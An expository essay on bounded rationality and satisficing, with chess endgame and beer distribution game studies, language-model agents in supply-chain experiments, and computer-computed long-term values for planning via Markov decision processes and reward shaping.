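# Bounded rationality and AI that works out consequences before people decide

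## Why people cannot think every decision through

Bounded rationality is decision-making by an agent whose information, time and computing power are limited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 as shorthand for a proposal to replace the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory with one closer to real people. The idea has since spread through economics, psychology and computer science.

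Computers can follow some chains of consequences much further than people can, so a machine could work out what the options would lead to before people choose. Whether people would then decide better depends on what was wrong with their decisions without the machine.

### What a perfect choice would demand

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon criticized the idea of "economic man", who knows his options, knows what follows from each and has a stable ranking of the results. Simon broke this model of choice into four parts: a set of options, a set of possible outcomes, a payoff for each outcome, and information about which option leads to which outcome. The standard rules of rational choice all use these parts. Under the most common rule, the chooser multiplies the payoff of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the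 highest total. A more cautious chooser picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

To follow either rule, a person must put a definite value on every possible outcome, which requires knowing all the outcomes in advance. The person must also be able to rank any two outcomes or call them equal. The probability rule further requires a probability for every outcome of every option. Simon wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people do or can perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He based this on everyday experience and introspection, and he conceded that the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious mind.

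The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. They already know, in principle, everything that determines the answer. To comply fully with the theory, they would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

### Satisficing

Simon's alternative starts by simplifying the payoffs. In his 1955 example, a man selling his house considers any price of $15,000 or more satisfactory and anything less unsatisfactory. Psychologists call such a threshold an aspiration level. The seller then only has to consider offers as they arrive and accept the first one that meets it. More generally, a person decides which outcomes would be good enough, then searches until they find an option whose possible outcomes are all among them.

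In a follow-up paper of 1956, Simon used the word "satisfice" for searching until an option is good enough, then stopping. He also compared economists' models of choice with psychologists' models of learning. The learning models assumed far less computing power and fitted behaviour rather better in the few situations where anyone had compared the two sets of predictions.

Even a rational seller may have to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing that an offer of $25,000 will follow, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. The seller therefore needs some threshold for accepting an offer. In Simon's account, this threshold, or aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the search does not go on forever. A more persistent person might keep the threshold the same and look for new options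 instead.

### Decision trees and long-term value

A decision tree shows how much work satisficing saves. Each situation is a fork, each available action is a branch, and each branch leads to another fork. A chess position has about 35 legal moves. Two moves ahead there are 35 × 35, or 1,225, possible sequences, and three moves ahead there are 42,875. Four moves ahead, when each player has moved only twice, there are about 1.5 million.

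Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ possible sixteen-move sequences in chess. He then tried two middle-game positions, looking in each for a move that might lead to a clearly won position and checking the opponent's replies to it. He examined fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. The experiment was small, with one player and two positions, but the difference is enormous. The method works only if enough of the truly winning positions also look like wins to the player.

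A person's planning depth is the number of steps ahead they consider before acting. Outside chess, people rarely plan every part of a task to the same depth. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone packing a bag three hours before a flight, who plans how to finish packing and get a car but leaves the route from security to the gate for later. To test whether people ration their planning in this way, the researchers gave 50 participants 50 small mazes on a screen and timed how long each person waited before the first move. People waited longer on mazes where the researchers' model predicted more planning at the start. The relation was modest, accounting for about 12% of the variation in waiting time between mazes. The number of positions that a standard search program had to examine accounted for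 almost none of that variation.

Anyone who stops calculating partway down a decision tree needs to estimate how good the situation is at that point. The situation's long-term value is the total reward a person can expect from it if they make every later choice as well as possible. Simon's version of this idea split the payoff of a choice into what it brings immediately and the position it leaves the chooser in.

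His example of a house seller shows how the two fit together. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $10,000, $16,000 or $20,000, and that the house must be sold by the third day. On day three the seller must take whatever comes, which is worth $15,333 on average. On day two he should therefore refuse $10,000 and accept either of the others, which makes an unsold house worth $17,111 on average at the start of that day. So on day one he should turn down $16,000. A seller with the same facts and correct arithmetic who looked only one day ahead would compare the $16,000 with tomorrow's average offer of $15,333, accept, and give up $1,111 in expectation.

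The calculation was easy because the example supplied the chances of every future offer. Simon pointed out that a real seller would need almost complete information of that kind to do the same calculation. Without it, the seller will probably start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

### Four limits, and which of them a computer could relieve

Bad decisions can come from quite different shortages, and the house sale has room for all of them.

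**People can overlook options.** The seller weighs the offer against waiting and never thinks of renting out the house for a year. Simon's model distinguishes the options that exist from those a person considers. A computer can add options to the list, or shorten a list that is too long to examine. But a program that only ranks the options its designers gave it will miss any they left out. Simon noticed that students and friends given a problem with an alarming gamble kept trying to invent options the problem did not allow.

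**Looking too few steps ahead** is the mistake of the seller who accepts $16,000 on day one. Computers have their clearest advantage here, because if the rules and the probabilities are known, the rest is calculation.

People may also decide badly because they have wrong beliefs about how the world responds. A seller may think prices are rising when they are falling, for example. A computer helps him only if its data or model is better than his beliefs. If it uses his mistaken forecast to calculate thirty days ahead instead of one, its answer will be more precise but still wrong.

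**People may not know what they want.** The seller may not know how much he will miss the garden. People choosing between jobs have to weigh salary, climate and prestige, which share no common unit. Some preferences form only with experience; in Simon's example, nobody knows how well they like cheese until they have eaten some. A computer can help someone find out by describing the alternatives vividly, but there is no correct weighting for it to look up. The problem also affects AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), recent alignment proposals draw on theories of limited reasoning because people have limited cognitive abilities and perhaps not even rational preferences.

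The case for machine help is therefore strongest for working out consequences, conditional for forming beliefs and listing options, and weakest for determining what people want. Real decisions usually combine these tasks, which makes it easy to credit a machine with solving a problem that it has only shifted to another part of the decision.

### Are rules of thumb mistakes?

Satisficing is a heuristic, a simple rule for reaching a judgement or a decision. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether heuristics mostly cause mistakes. If they do, a machine that replaces them with calculation should do a lot of good.

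Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman stressed that people make systematic errors. In one of their problems, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness to a night-time hit-and-run identifies the cab as Blue, and tests show that the witness gets the colour right 80% of the time. The task is to estimate the probability that the cab was Blue. Out of 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Blue cabs, and the witness would call 12 of them Blue. The other 85 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of those Blue. The cab is therefore Blue in 12 cases out of 29, or about 41%. Several hundred people answered versions of the question, and the most common answer was 80%. People who gave it relied on the witness's accuracy and ignored how rare Blue cabs are.

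Some errors of this kind shrink when the task changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related experiment in which participants stopped neglecting the background rates when they drew the cases blindly from an urn. In another problem, 77% of people judged two things together to be likelier than one of them alone. Rewording the question to ask about frequency instead of probability cut that share to 27%, so the wording contributed more to the error than limited calculation did.

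Gerd Gigerenzer goes further in his objection, arguing that under uncertainty a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one. His best-known example, take-the-best, is a rule for guessing which of two cities is larger. The guesser starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a professional football team. If only one city has a team, the guesser picks that city and ignores everything else. If the clue does not separate them, the guesser moves to the next clue. In tests on many data sets, this rule predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, particularly when there were few past cases to learn from. This is because a flexible method fitted to a small sample also fits chance patterns in that sample. A simpler rule is biased, but its predictions vary less from one sample to the next, so its total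 error can be smaller.

This result is real but narrower than it may sound. Take-the-best needs its clues ranked by reliability beforehand, and the count of how few clues it looks up leaves out the work of ranking them. Nick Chater and colleagues also found that ordinary machine-learning methods, which the original contests had left out, did just as well. Still, the success of take-the-best gives reason to doubt that more computation means better advice, since a computer with little data can overfit too.

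The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the quarrel as a substantive disagreement about what standard people should meet, though Kahneman and Tversky thought it was only about words. The encyclopedia's view seems right, because the two camps can agree on what someone did and still disagree about whether it was a mistake.

### When further thinking is worth its cost

Resource rationality offers a standard that both camps could in principle use. It judges a way of deciding by the quality of its choices minus the cost of the thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a situation as the one, among those a brain can carry out, with the highest value of

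expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking.

Thinking a decision through mainly uses up time and attention that could go to the next one. The same trade-off applies to each step of thought. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the "value of computation" as the expected improvement in the decision minus the value of the time and effort spent deliberating, so a person should stop when the next step would take more time and effort than its likely benefit justifies. Savage's gambler, who bets on a digit of π, should not compute the digit if the work would outweigh the likely gain.

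In one example from Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, people chose among several bets with a top payoff of 25 cents, and looking up each payoff cost the equivalent of one cent. A program searching for the best strategy found a form of satisficing, in which a person checks what each bet pays in its most likely outcome and takes the first that pays about 16 cents or more. In an experiment, people used this strategy very often in settings where it was the best one. Across several such settings, however, their decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

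By this standard, people can also think too much. Lieder and Griffiths cite work on quick perceptual judgements, such as whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, in which people gathered more evidence than was worth the time.

Simon anticipated this idea and doubted it. He wrote that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if the costs of searching were measurable, but that the chooser does not generally know those costs. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to solve the equation in their heads, because evolution and learning have already equipped them with heuristics that roughly solve it. They say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. When a model's predictions fail, researchers may also revise the mental costs they assumed, and with enough freedom to do so, they can make a great deal of behaviour look sensible.

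Even a rough estimate of the quality of a choice minus the time and effort of making it is useful for judging machine help. A computer can improve the choice, reduce the time and effort needed to reach it, or both. It also adds work, because someone has to read the output, understand it and decide whether to believe it. A perfect forecast that takes a busy doctor ten minutes to interpret may be less useful than a crude one that takes ten seconds.

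### Kinds of help, and how to tell whether they worked

A machine could help the house seller in four ways. It could show him what he is likely to end up with if he accepts today's offer and if he waits. A tool that sets out options and their likely outcomes but leaves the choice to the person is a decision aid. The machine could also narrow the options by removing offers he would not accept under any sensible plan, and let him choose among the rest. It could warn him only when he is about to make an error, such as taking $16,000 on day one. Or it could recommend that he refuse the offer.

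These leave him with different amounts of work. A description still leaves him to compare and weigh, so it does little for someone too busy to read it. A recommendation saves nearly all of that effort, but it depends on an assumption about what he wants, and a seller who sees only the word "refuse" may not notice the assumption. Narrowing the options can also hide an assumption, in the choice of which ones to remove. A warning requires almost no effort from him until it appears, and then its value depends on how often such warnings are right.

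Four more terms describe what can happen when a machine helps a person decide. Suppose a person deciding alone gets 70 cases in 100 right, and a machine alone gets 80. Augmentation means the person does better with the machine than alone, so any joint score above 70 counts. Complementarity means that together they do better than either does alone, which here requires a score above 80.

Overreliance is following the machine when it is wrong and the person alone would have been right. Suppose the person alone would have avoided 12 of the machine's 20 errors. Someone who always follows the machine scores 80, which is a clear case of augmentation, but they overrely on it in those 12 cases. To score above 80, they must catch some of those errors without overruling the machine too often when it is right. A person's average score can therefore improve even though they have stopped checking the machine's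 answers.

Deference means letting the machine settle a choice, even one with no single right answer. A home seller might prefer a lower offer from a family who will keep the garden. This preference isn't an error, so if he gives it up because a program told him to refuse the offer, the change won't show up in a count of errors.

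## Chess and the beer distribution game: what short look-ahead costs

Researchers can measure what people lose by not looking far enough ahead only if they know the best decision, and for most decisions nobody does. Two games provide something close to it. In chess, computers have worked out the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left, so researchers can check millions of real moves against those results. In the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise about ordering stock, they can compare what players spent with what they would have spent by following a simple ordering rule.

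People play both games badly, for different reasons. Chess has too many possible lines of play for anyone to follow them all. The beer game needs hardly any calculation, but players do badly when they forget the orders they have already placed that haven't arrived yet.

### Endgame tables

An endgame table lists every possible chess position with up to a certain number of pieces. For each position, it gives the long-term value, which is whether the game ends in a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly from there.

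Programmers build the table backwards from checkmate because the value is certain only at the end, which is also why the house seller's calculation started on the last day. A program first lists all the positions and marks every checkmate as lost for the player whose turn it is. It then marks a position as won if the player can move into one of those checkmates, and as lost if every legal move gives the opponent a won position. The program repeats these two steps, working further back from the end each time, until a pass adds nothing new. Any position still unmarked is a draw. The program can also record how many moves each win takes.

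This certainty requires a lot of storage. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) note in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* that tables for six pieces are manageable, but those for seven take more than 100 terabytes. A game starts with 32 pieces, so the tables cover only its last stage. The researchers still preferred them to chess engines, the programs that now beat the best human players, because an engine only estimates which move is better. If two moves lead to the same result, a player who picks the one the engine ranks lower hasn't made a mistake.

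### What predicts a blunder

Anderson and colleagues defined a blunder as a move that worsens the result a player could have forced, such as one that turns a win into a draw. They took about 200 million online amateur games and about a million games from international tournaments. They kept only positions with six or fewer pieces in which the player could still force a win or a draw. That left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

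They then compared three possible explanations for blunders: the player's skill, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position. They measured skill by the player's rating, a number based on past results. Most amateurs have ratings between 1000 and 2000, and the world's best are above 2600. They measured difficulty mainly by the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they called the blunder potential.

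That share turned out to matter a great deal. Anderson and colleagues found that a rough formula fits the data quite well:

chance of a blunder = bad moves ÷ (c × good moves + bad moves)

Here c, which measures how strongly players favour a good move over a bad one, was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. If five of the ten legal moves in a position are blunders, the formula gives amateurs a 6% chance of blundering and tournament players a 1% chance. If nine are blunders, the chances rise to about 38% and 8%. In the actual games, players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

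The researchers also trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder, using a set of cases in which half were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 55% of the time when given only the players' ratings and 53% when given only the time remaining. It reached 75% with measures of the position's difficulty, and adding ratings and time remaining did not improve this.

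Skill still matters. A player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200, because a small advantage on each move adds up over a game. When Anderson and colleagues compared players facing the same position, ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. In a few common positions, however, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

In the amateur games, each player had three minutes for all their moves, and the blunder rate rose sharply only when a player had about ten seconds left. Players blundered more often on moves they spent longer on, presumably because they stopped to think when they were unsure what to do.

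A machine that warned people about dangerous positions might help, since the position predicts errors much better than the player does and people are not especially good at spotting the danger themselves. When the researchers showed chess players pairs of positions and asked in which one a player had blundered, they were right 69% of the time, against 79% for the program. But the program relied mainly on the share of bad moves, which came from an endgame table that already contains the right move. Outside solved games, a warning system would have to estimate the danger some other way.

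### Stopping at a move that looks good enough

The blunder potential counts the possible mistakes, regardless of how far ahead their consequences lie. Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, measured that distance directly. They defined the depth of a winning move as the number of moves until checkmate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible.

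The study covered about 227 million endgame decisions by some 237,000 experienced players on the website Lichess. In every position, the player had at least one winning move and at least one move that gave up the win. On average, 15.5 of the 20.6 legal moves were winning, and players made a mistake about 6% of the time, roughly a quarter of the error rate of random play. Players went on to win 74% of games after a winning move and 31% after a mistake. They also made more mistakes when even the quickest win took many moves.

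The researchers ran an experiment with nearly 4,000 online players to test whether depth makes moves harder to judge. Each player saw up to 25 positions with one move highlighted and said whether that move was winning, drawing or losing. Players misjudged 31% of the winning and losing moves, and this error rate rose by about nine percentage points for every additional 14 moves of depth.

Salant and Spenkuch were mainly interested in how people choose among moves they cannot judge reliably. Satisficing and maximizing lead to opposite predictions when a position has three winning moves, A, B and C, and A's win becomes much longer and so harder to see.

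A satisficer is now more likely to look at A, fail to see that it wins and go on to the next move, so she plays B and C more often. A maximizer judges several moves and plays the one that looks best. His estimates of A are now less accurate, so some are much too high, and in those cases he chooses A. As a result, he plays B and C less often.

In the Lichess data, the other winning moves became more popular, as satisficing predicts. This also held in games with long time limits and in positions with ten or fewer legal moves, where comparing all the moves should be easiest. Salant and Spenkuch then tested each of the 61,337 players with at least a thousand recorded decisions and could reject maximization for more than 80% of them.

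Players may avoid deep moves simply because they like quick wins. To check this, the researchers repeated the test on moves of equal depth, measuring complexity by the number of replies open to the opponent. Among these moves, those that allowed more replies tended to lead to shorter games. A taste for quick wins would therefore have pushed the result in the opposite direction, but it stayed the same. The test rules out only a particular family of maximizing models, so other explanations remain possible.

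Satisficing itself did little harm in these endgames, because all winning moves have the same value and a player who correctly recognizes one has no reason to keep looking. The losses came from misjudging moves with distant consequences. A machine could prevent these losses by showing players what each move leads to, even if the players still took the first good move they found.

### Measuring how far ahead people look

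Neither chess study measured how many moves ahead anyone looked. Researchers can't observe planning directly, so they have to infer its depth from the moves people make. They often use a version of four-in-a-row in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules are simple, but *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* puts the number of unfinished positions at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶.

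The method starts with a program that chooses moves by searching a decision tree. It scores the positions it can reach, follows promising lines further and, after each step, has some chance of stopping. Researchers adjust the program's settings until its moves resemble a particular person's as closely as possible. If the best match seldom stops early, they infer that the person plans deeply.

Van Opheusden and colleagues used this approach in a 2023 paper in *Nature* and found that planning depth grows with expertise. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* takes its expert model from that line of work. The data came from people who had played for hours, and their average fitted setting corresponds to a search about five moves deep. The same paper's newcomer model searches less deeply and scores positions more simply.

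These depths are estimates from the best-fitting program, so they are only as accurate as that program. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* says its model already helps explain how people plan but could be refined. A player who recognizes a strong pattern at a glance could also make the same moves as one who calculated ahead. The difference matters for decision support because an expert may be better than a beginner both at looking further ahead and at judging the position where the search stops, and a computer could supply either ability.

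### Dropping a line after a large loss

People look further ahead along some branches than others. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had people plan sequences of choices that brought gains and losses. When a sequence included a large loss, people tended not to consider what came after the loss.

Suppose one path costs £100 at first and later pays £150, while another costs £10 and later pays £20. The first path is better by £40. Someone who stops examining a path when they see a large loss will never see the £150 and will take the second path. In chess, someone with the same habit would miss a winning combination that begins by giving up the queen.

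Huys and colleagues found that the habit was reflexive and persisted even when it was overwhelmingly counterproductive. It also went beyond loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A loss-averse person considers the £150 but may decide that it doesn't make up for losing £100, whereas a person who has dropped the line never considers the £150.

A computer should easily be able to help people avoid this kind of error, since a program can follow a line past a loss as readily as past a gain. But the person may still not accept the loss.

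### The beer distribution game

The beer distribution game dates from the 1960s, and business schools still use it. Four players run a supply chain. Customers buy beer from a retailer, who orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory that brews it. Each week, every player decides only how many cases to order or, at the factory, how many to brew.

Orders and shipments take time to move along the chain, so beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it, and later if the supplier has run out. Each week, a player pays 50 cents for every case in stock and a dollar for every case they owe a customer but can't deliver. The team tries to minimize its total cost, but its members aren't allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

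Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed games played by students and business executives. The study appeared in *Management Science* in 1989. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from week 5 onward, and this change was the only disturbance in the game.

The average team spent $2,028. The system is too complex for Sterman to have calculated the true optimum, so he used a simple ordering rule as a benchmark. With the best settings and no more information than the players had, the rule cost $204, about a tenth as much. The comparison is a little unfair to the players, since he found those settings by testing many on the same demand pattern the players faced, though the true optimum may be cheaper still. Sterman also had to discard 37 of his 48 games because of bookkeeping errors, and the discarded games tended to be the worse ones.

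The teams' orders swung up and down, and the swings grew with distance from the customer, a pattern economists call the bullwhip effect. Customers had raised their weekly purchases by four cases. By the time the change reached the factory, its orders rose by an average of 28 cases, to a peak of 32. Players ran out of beer, then ended up with far more than they needed.

### Ordering the same beer twice

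Sterman found that a short formula accounts for about 71% of the variation in players' orders:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer on the way)

Here a is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct at once, and b is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). The average b was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the beer on order. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, because the first one hasn't come yet.

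A simplified example shows the effect of b = 0. A shop has been selling four cases a week and ordering four, with deliveries arriving three weeks after each order. It has 12 cases in stock and wants to keep 12. In week 1, sales rise to eight cases a week and stay there. Each week the shop receives its delivery, sells eight cases and then places an order.

The first manager ignores beer that she has ordered but not yet received. She orders eight cases to replace what she sold, plus however many she needs to bring the stock back to 12. The second manager does the same but also checks the beer on the way. He sells eight cases a week and deliveries take three weeks, so he needs 16 cases already on order each time he places a new order. He orders more if there are fewer than 16 and less if there are more.

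| Week | Stock, ignoring beer on the way | Order | Stock, counting beer on the way | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

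The first manager's customers buy exactly eight cases of beer every week. In week 1 she is four cases below her target stock and orders 12. That beer can't arrive before week 4, so in week 2 her stock is even lower. She orders for the whole shortage again, and does the same in week 3. Her first large delivery arrives in week 4, but she is still eight cases below her target, so she orders another 16 although 36 are already on the way. By week 7 she has 32 cases in stock. She orders nothing for four weeks, runs out by week 12 and starts over-ordering again.

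The second manager places one large order, in week 1. It is bigger than hers because he notices that the beer already on the way would cover sales of four a week but not eight. From then on he orders eight a week, and by week 4 his stock is back at 12.

One of Sterman's teams showed the same pattern in a real game. Its factory player ignored the beer already on the way and tried to make up about two-thirds of the shortfall each week. The player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory's stock later reached 69 cases, when the distributor was ordering only about five a week. On another team, the distributor's orders swung even more, but the factory player counted all the beer on the way, and the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

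### Why better arithmetic would not have helped

The first manager's arithmetic is correct, and so is her forecast of sales of eight a week, but her formula lacks a term. Like the house seller with a mistaken forecast, she would gain nothing by looking further ahead. A program that simulated the next 50 weeks would recommend the same orders she placed if it assumed that beer arrives as soon as someone orders it.

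Sterman's data give a rough estimate of how much of the loss came from careless or erratic play. He replaced each player with the formula that best described that player's decisions, which kept the player's policy but removed the week-to-week inconsistency. Costs fell by about 5%. The average team had spent ten times the benchmark, so nearly all the excess came from the players' policies.

The players themselves blamed customer demand. After the game, Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and some refused to believe the true figures. When he asked how they could do better, many wanted better demand forecasts. A machine that forecast demand accurately would not have addressed the cause of their trouble.

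### Better information and practice

Later experiments tested whether people order more steadily when they have more information. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player the probability of each level of customer demand. The bullwhip effect persisted, as we would expect if bad forecasts are not its main cause.

Experimenters also let players see the stock held along the chain. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions (2025)*, this reduced the swings but did not eliminate them. That fits the worked example reasonably well. Knowing how much beer their suppliers hold helps players understand the chain, but they can still fail to subtract what they have already ordered.

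Practice may help more. Fu and Gonzalez had people play the beer game repeatedly, and the players improved significantly, despite earlier doubts about whether people can learn to manage systems of this kind. So the mistake isn't a fixed limit of the human mind. But a manager who orders stock for a real business may see only a few full cycles, and will explain each one differently.

### AI agents in the same game

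In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with AI agents based on language models and compared the agents' costs with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech.

Older models ran up roughly double the students' costs. Among newer models that reason step by step before answering, GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33% relative to the students with no special preparation, and Qwen-3 4B, a small model, cut them by 77% under the same conditions. The best setup cut costs by 80%, but it gave the agents spending limits and information about customer demand that players in the standard game don't have, so the 77% is the fairer comparison. All these models date from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

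The agents' costs varied widely from run to run, a serious weakness that the averages hide. Long and colleagues ran each game 30 times with the same customer demand and instructions. Teams of GPT-5 mini agents had an average cost of 3,927, but their worst game cost 8,644. The differences between runs grew along the supply chain from the retailer to the factory, and they also grew as the weeks passed. They appeared even when customers bought four cases every week. A slightly odd order early in the game changes everyone's stock, and later orders respond to that change.

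The researchers had each agent answer many times and used the most common answer, which should have removed most of these differences if they were only random noise. They tried this with 10 answers and with 100, and the instability remained. They attribute it to faults in how the agents decide, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting beer they had ordered but not yet received. Taking the most common answer doesn't correct a mistake that the answers share. Sterman's players made these mistakes too.

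More information had mixed effects. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week lowered costs for all the models. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it helped a weaker model a lot, but the more advanced models did worse with this addition than with the current figure alone. Figures on stock and on beer on the way helped little and often made the swings larger. Evidently, giving an agent the relevant number did not ensure that the agent used it properly.

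A crude budget cap on each agent's orders worked better. It cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which had less panic buying to prevent.

Further training worked best. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games and judged each order by the costs from that week to the end of the game, not by how quickly it filled the shelf. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the highest cost in 30 games fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When they instead trained a separate model for each of the four positions on that position's costs alone, the swings shrank a little but the extreme orders remained.

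These experiments show that a machine can play the game better than students do, but not whether it can help a person play better, because the games had no human players. Advice from the untrained agents would also have been risky, because someone who saw one or two good games could easily have come to trust a system that occasionally runs up twice its average cost.

### Is short look-ahead a sensible saving of effort?

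Defenders of human judgement can reply that looking only a few steps ahead is often right by the standard of resource rationality.

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* gave people problems that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. At each level, the program that best matched people's first plans looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required. People who look two steps ahead in an easy problem may therefore be able to look much further in a harder one.

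People also save effort by leaving things out. For *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), Ho, Abel and colleagues asked 161 people to find their way through mazes with seven obstacles each, then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of the obstacles that mattered for choosing a route. Ho and colleagues conclude that people plan with a simplified version of the problem that balances usefulness against complexity.

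Looking far ahead can still be the best policy when effort is limited. In *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021) studied how someone should explore a very large decision tree when they can inspect only a limited number of points. In most conditions, the best policy was to consider about two options at each fork and follow them a long way. Considering many options but looking only a little way ahead was better when good outcomes were rare and the person could inspect very few points, though the advantage was usually slight.

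That result depends on the assumption that inspecting a distant point takes no more effort than inspecting a near one and provides just as much information. Real consequences usually become harder to foresee with distance, which is a reason to look less far ahead. Still, Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe show that limited effort by itself is a better reason to ignore options than to ignore consequences.

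Short look-ahead is easiest to defend in online chess. The Lichess players spent an average of 1.7 seconds on a move and were right 94% of the time, and a player who thought much longer about every move would lose on time. The habit of dropping a plan from consideration once it leads to a large loss is harder to defend. It may save effort, since most plans that begin with a large loss are bad, but Huys and colleagues found that people kept doing it even where it clearly left them worse off.

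In the beer game the defence mostly fails. The average team spent ten times the benchmark, yet a player can work out in seconds how much beer is on the way by adding up a few recent orders from the record sheet. The players simplified the problem, as people do in the mazes, but they left out the beer on the way, which mattered most. Their best excuse is that ignoring delays works well enough in much of daily life. Someone hammering a nail can keep hitting it until it is flush with the wood, because each blow takes effect at once.

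## Planning experiments in which a computer supplies the long-term value

People who look only one step ahead can still choose well if the value shown for each option already includes everything that will follow from it. In experiments from 2019, the cognitive scientist Falk Lieder and his colleagues had a computer calculate these values and show them to people as points. Scientific American's *“Cognitive Prosthesis” Enhances Productivity* took its title from their name for the tool. The computer solves the whole problem before the person makes any choices, which makes this a very literal case of computing consequences in advance.

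### Markov decision processes

To supply the long-term value, the computer needs a complete description of the task. This is usually a Markov decision process, which lists the situations a person can be in (called states), the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the person got there.

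A discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lieder's team set it to the probability that the task continues after each step. If a game has a one-in-six chance of ending after every move, γ is 5/6. A reward one step later counts for five-sixths as much because the player may never collect it.

The symbol for the long-term value of a state s is V∗(s). It obeys an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

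V∗(s) = the highest expected value of r + γV∗(s′) among the available actions

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The house seller's calculation used this equation without the symbols. The $17,111 was V∗ for an unsold house at the start of day two.

### Moving the future into the next step

Anyone who knew V∗ for every state could choose perfectly by looking one step ahead. Lieder's method builds that knowledge into the rewards, by adding to each action

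f = γV∗(s′) − V∗(s)

This is the discounted value of the state the person reaches, minus the value of the state they leave.

Suppose someone can either work or watch a video, and γ is 1. Working gives a reward of −2 now, because it takes effort, and leads to a state with value 10. Watching the video gives 1 now and leads to a state with value 0. The best total from the start is −2 + 10, so V∗ there is 8.

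| Choice | Reward now | Value of what follows | Added reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | −2 | 10 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 0 |
| Watch the video | 1 | 0 | 0 − 8 = −8 | −7 |

A person who compares only the immediate rewards picks the video, because 1 is more than −2. With the adjusted rewards, the same person picks work, because 0 is more than −7.

The trick works in every Markov decision process. V∗(s) is the same for all the actions in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. A perfect planner maximizes the remaining part, r + γV∗(s′). The best action has an average adjusted reward of 0, and any worse action has a negative average whose size is the long-run reward the person would lose by taking it.

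### Why the added rewards never change the best plan

Points can easily encourage the wrong thing. Suppose a fitness app gives 5 points for every step towards the gym and deducts none for steps away from it. A user could collect points all day by walking up and down the pavement.

The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to avoid this in 1999, while studying reward shaping, the practice of giving a learning machine extra rewards along the way. A designer can give every state s any number Φ(s) and add a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. The plans that were best before will still be best. Added rewards of any other form will change which plans are best in at least some problems. Lieder and Griffiths applied this theorem to people in an earlier conference paper, *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*.

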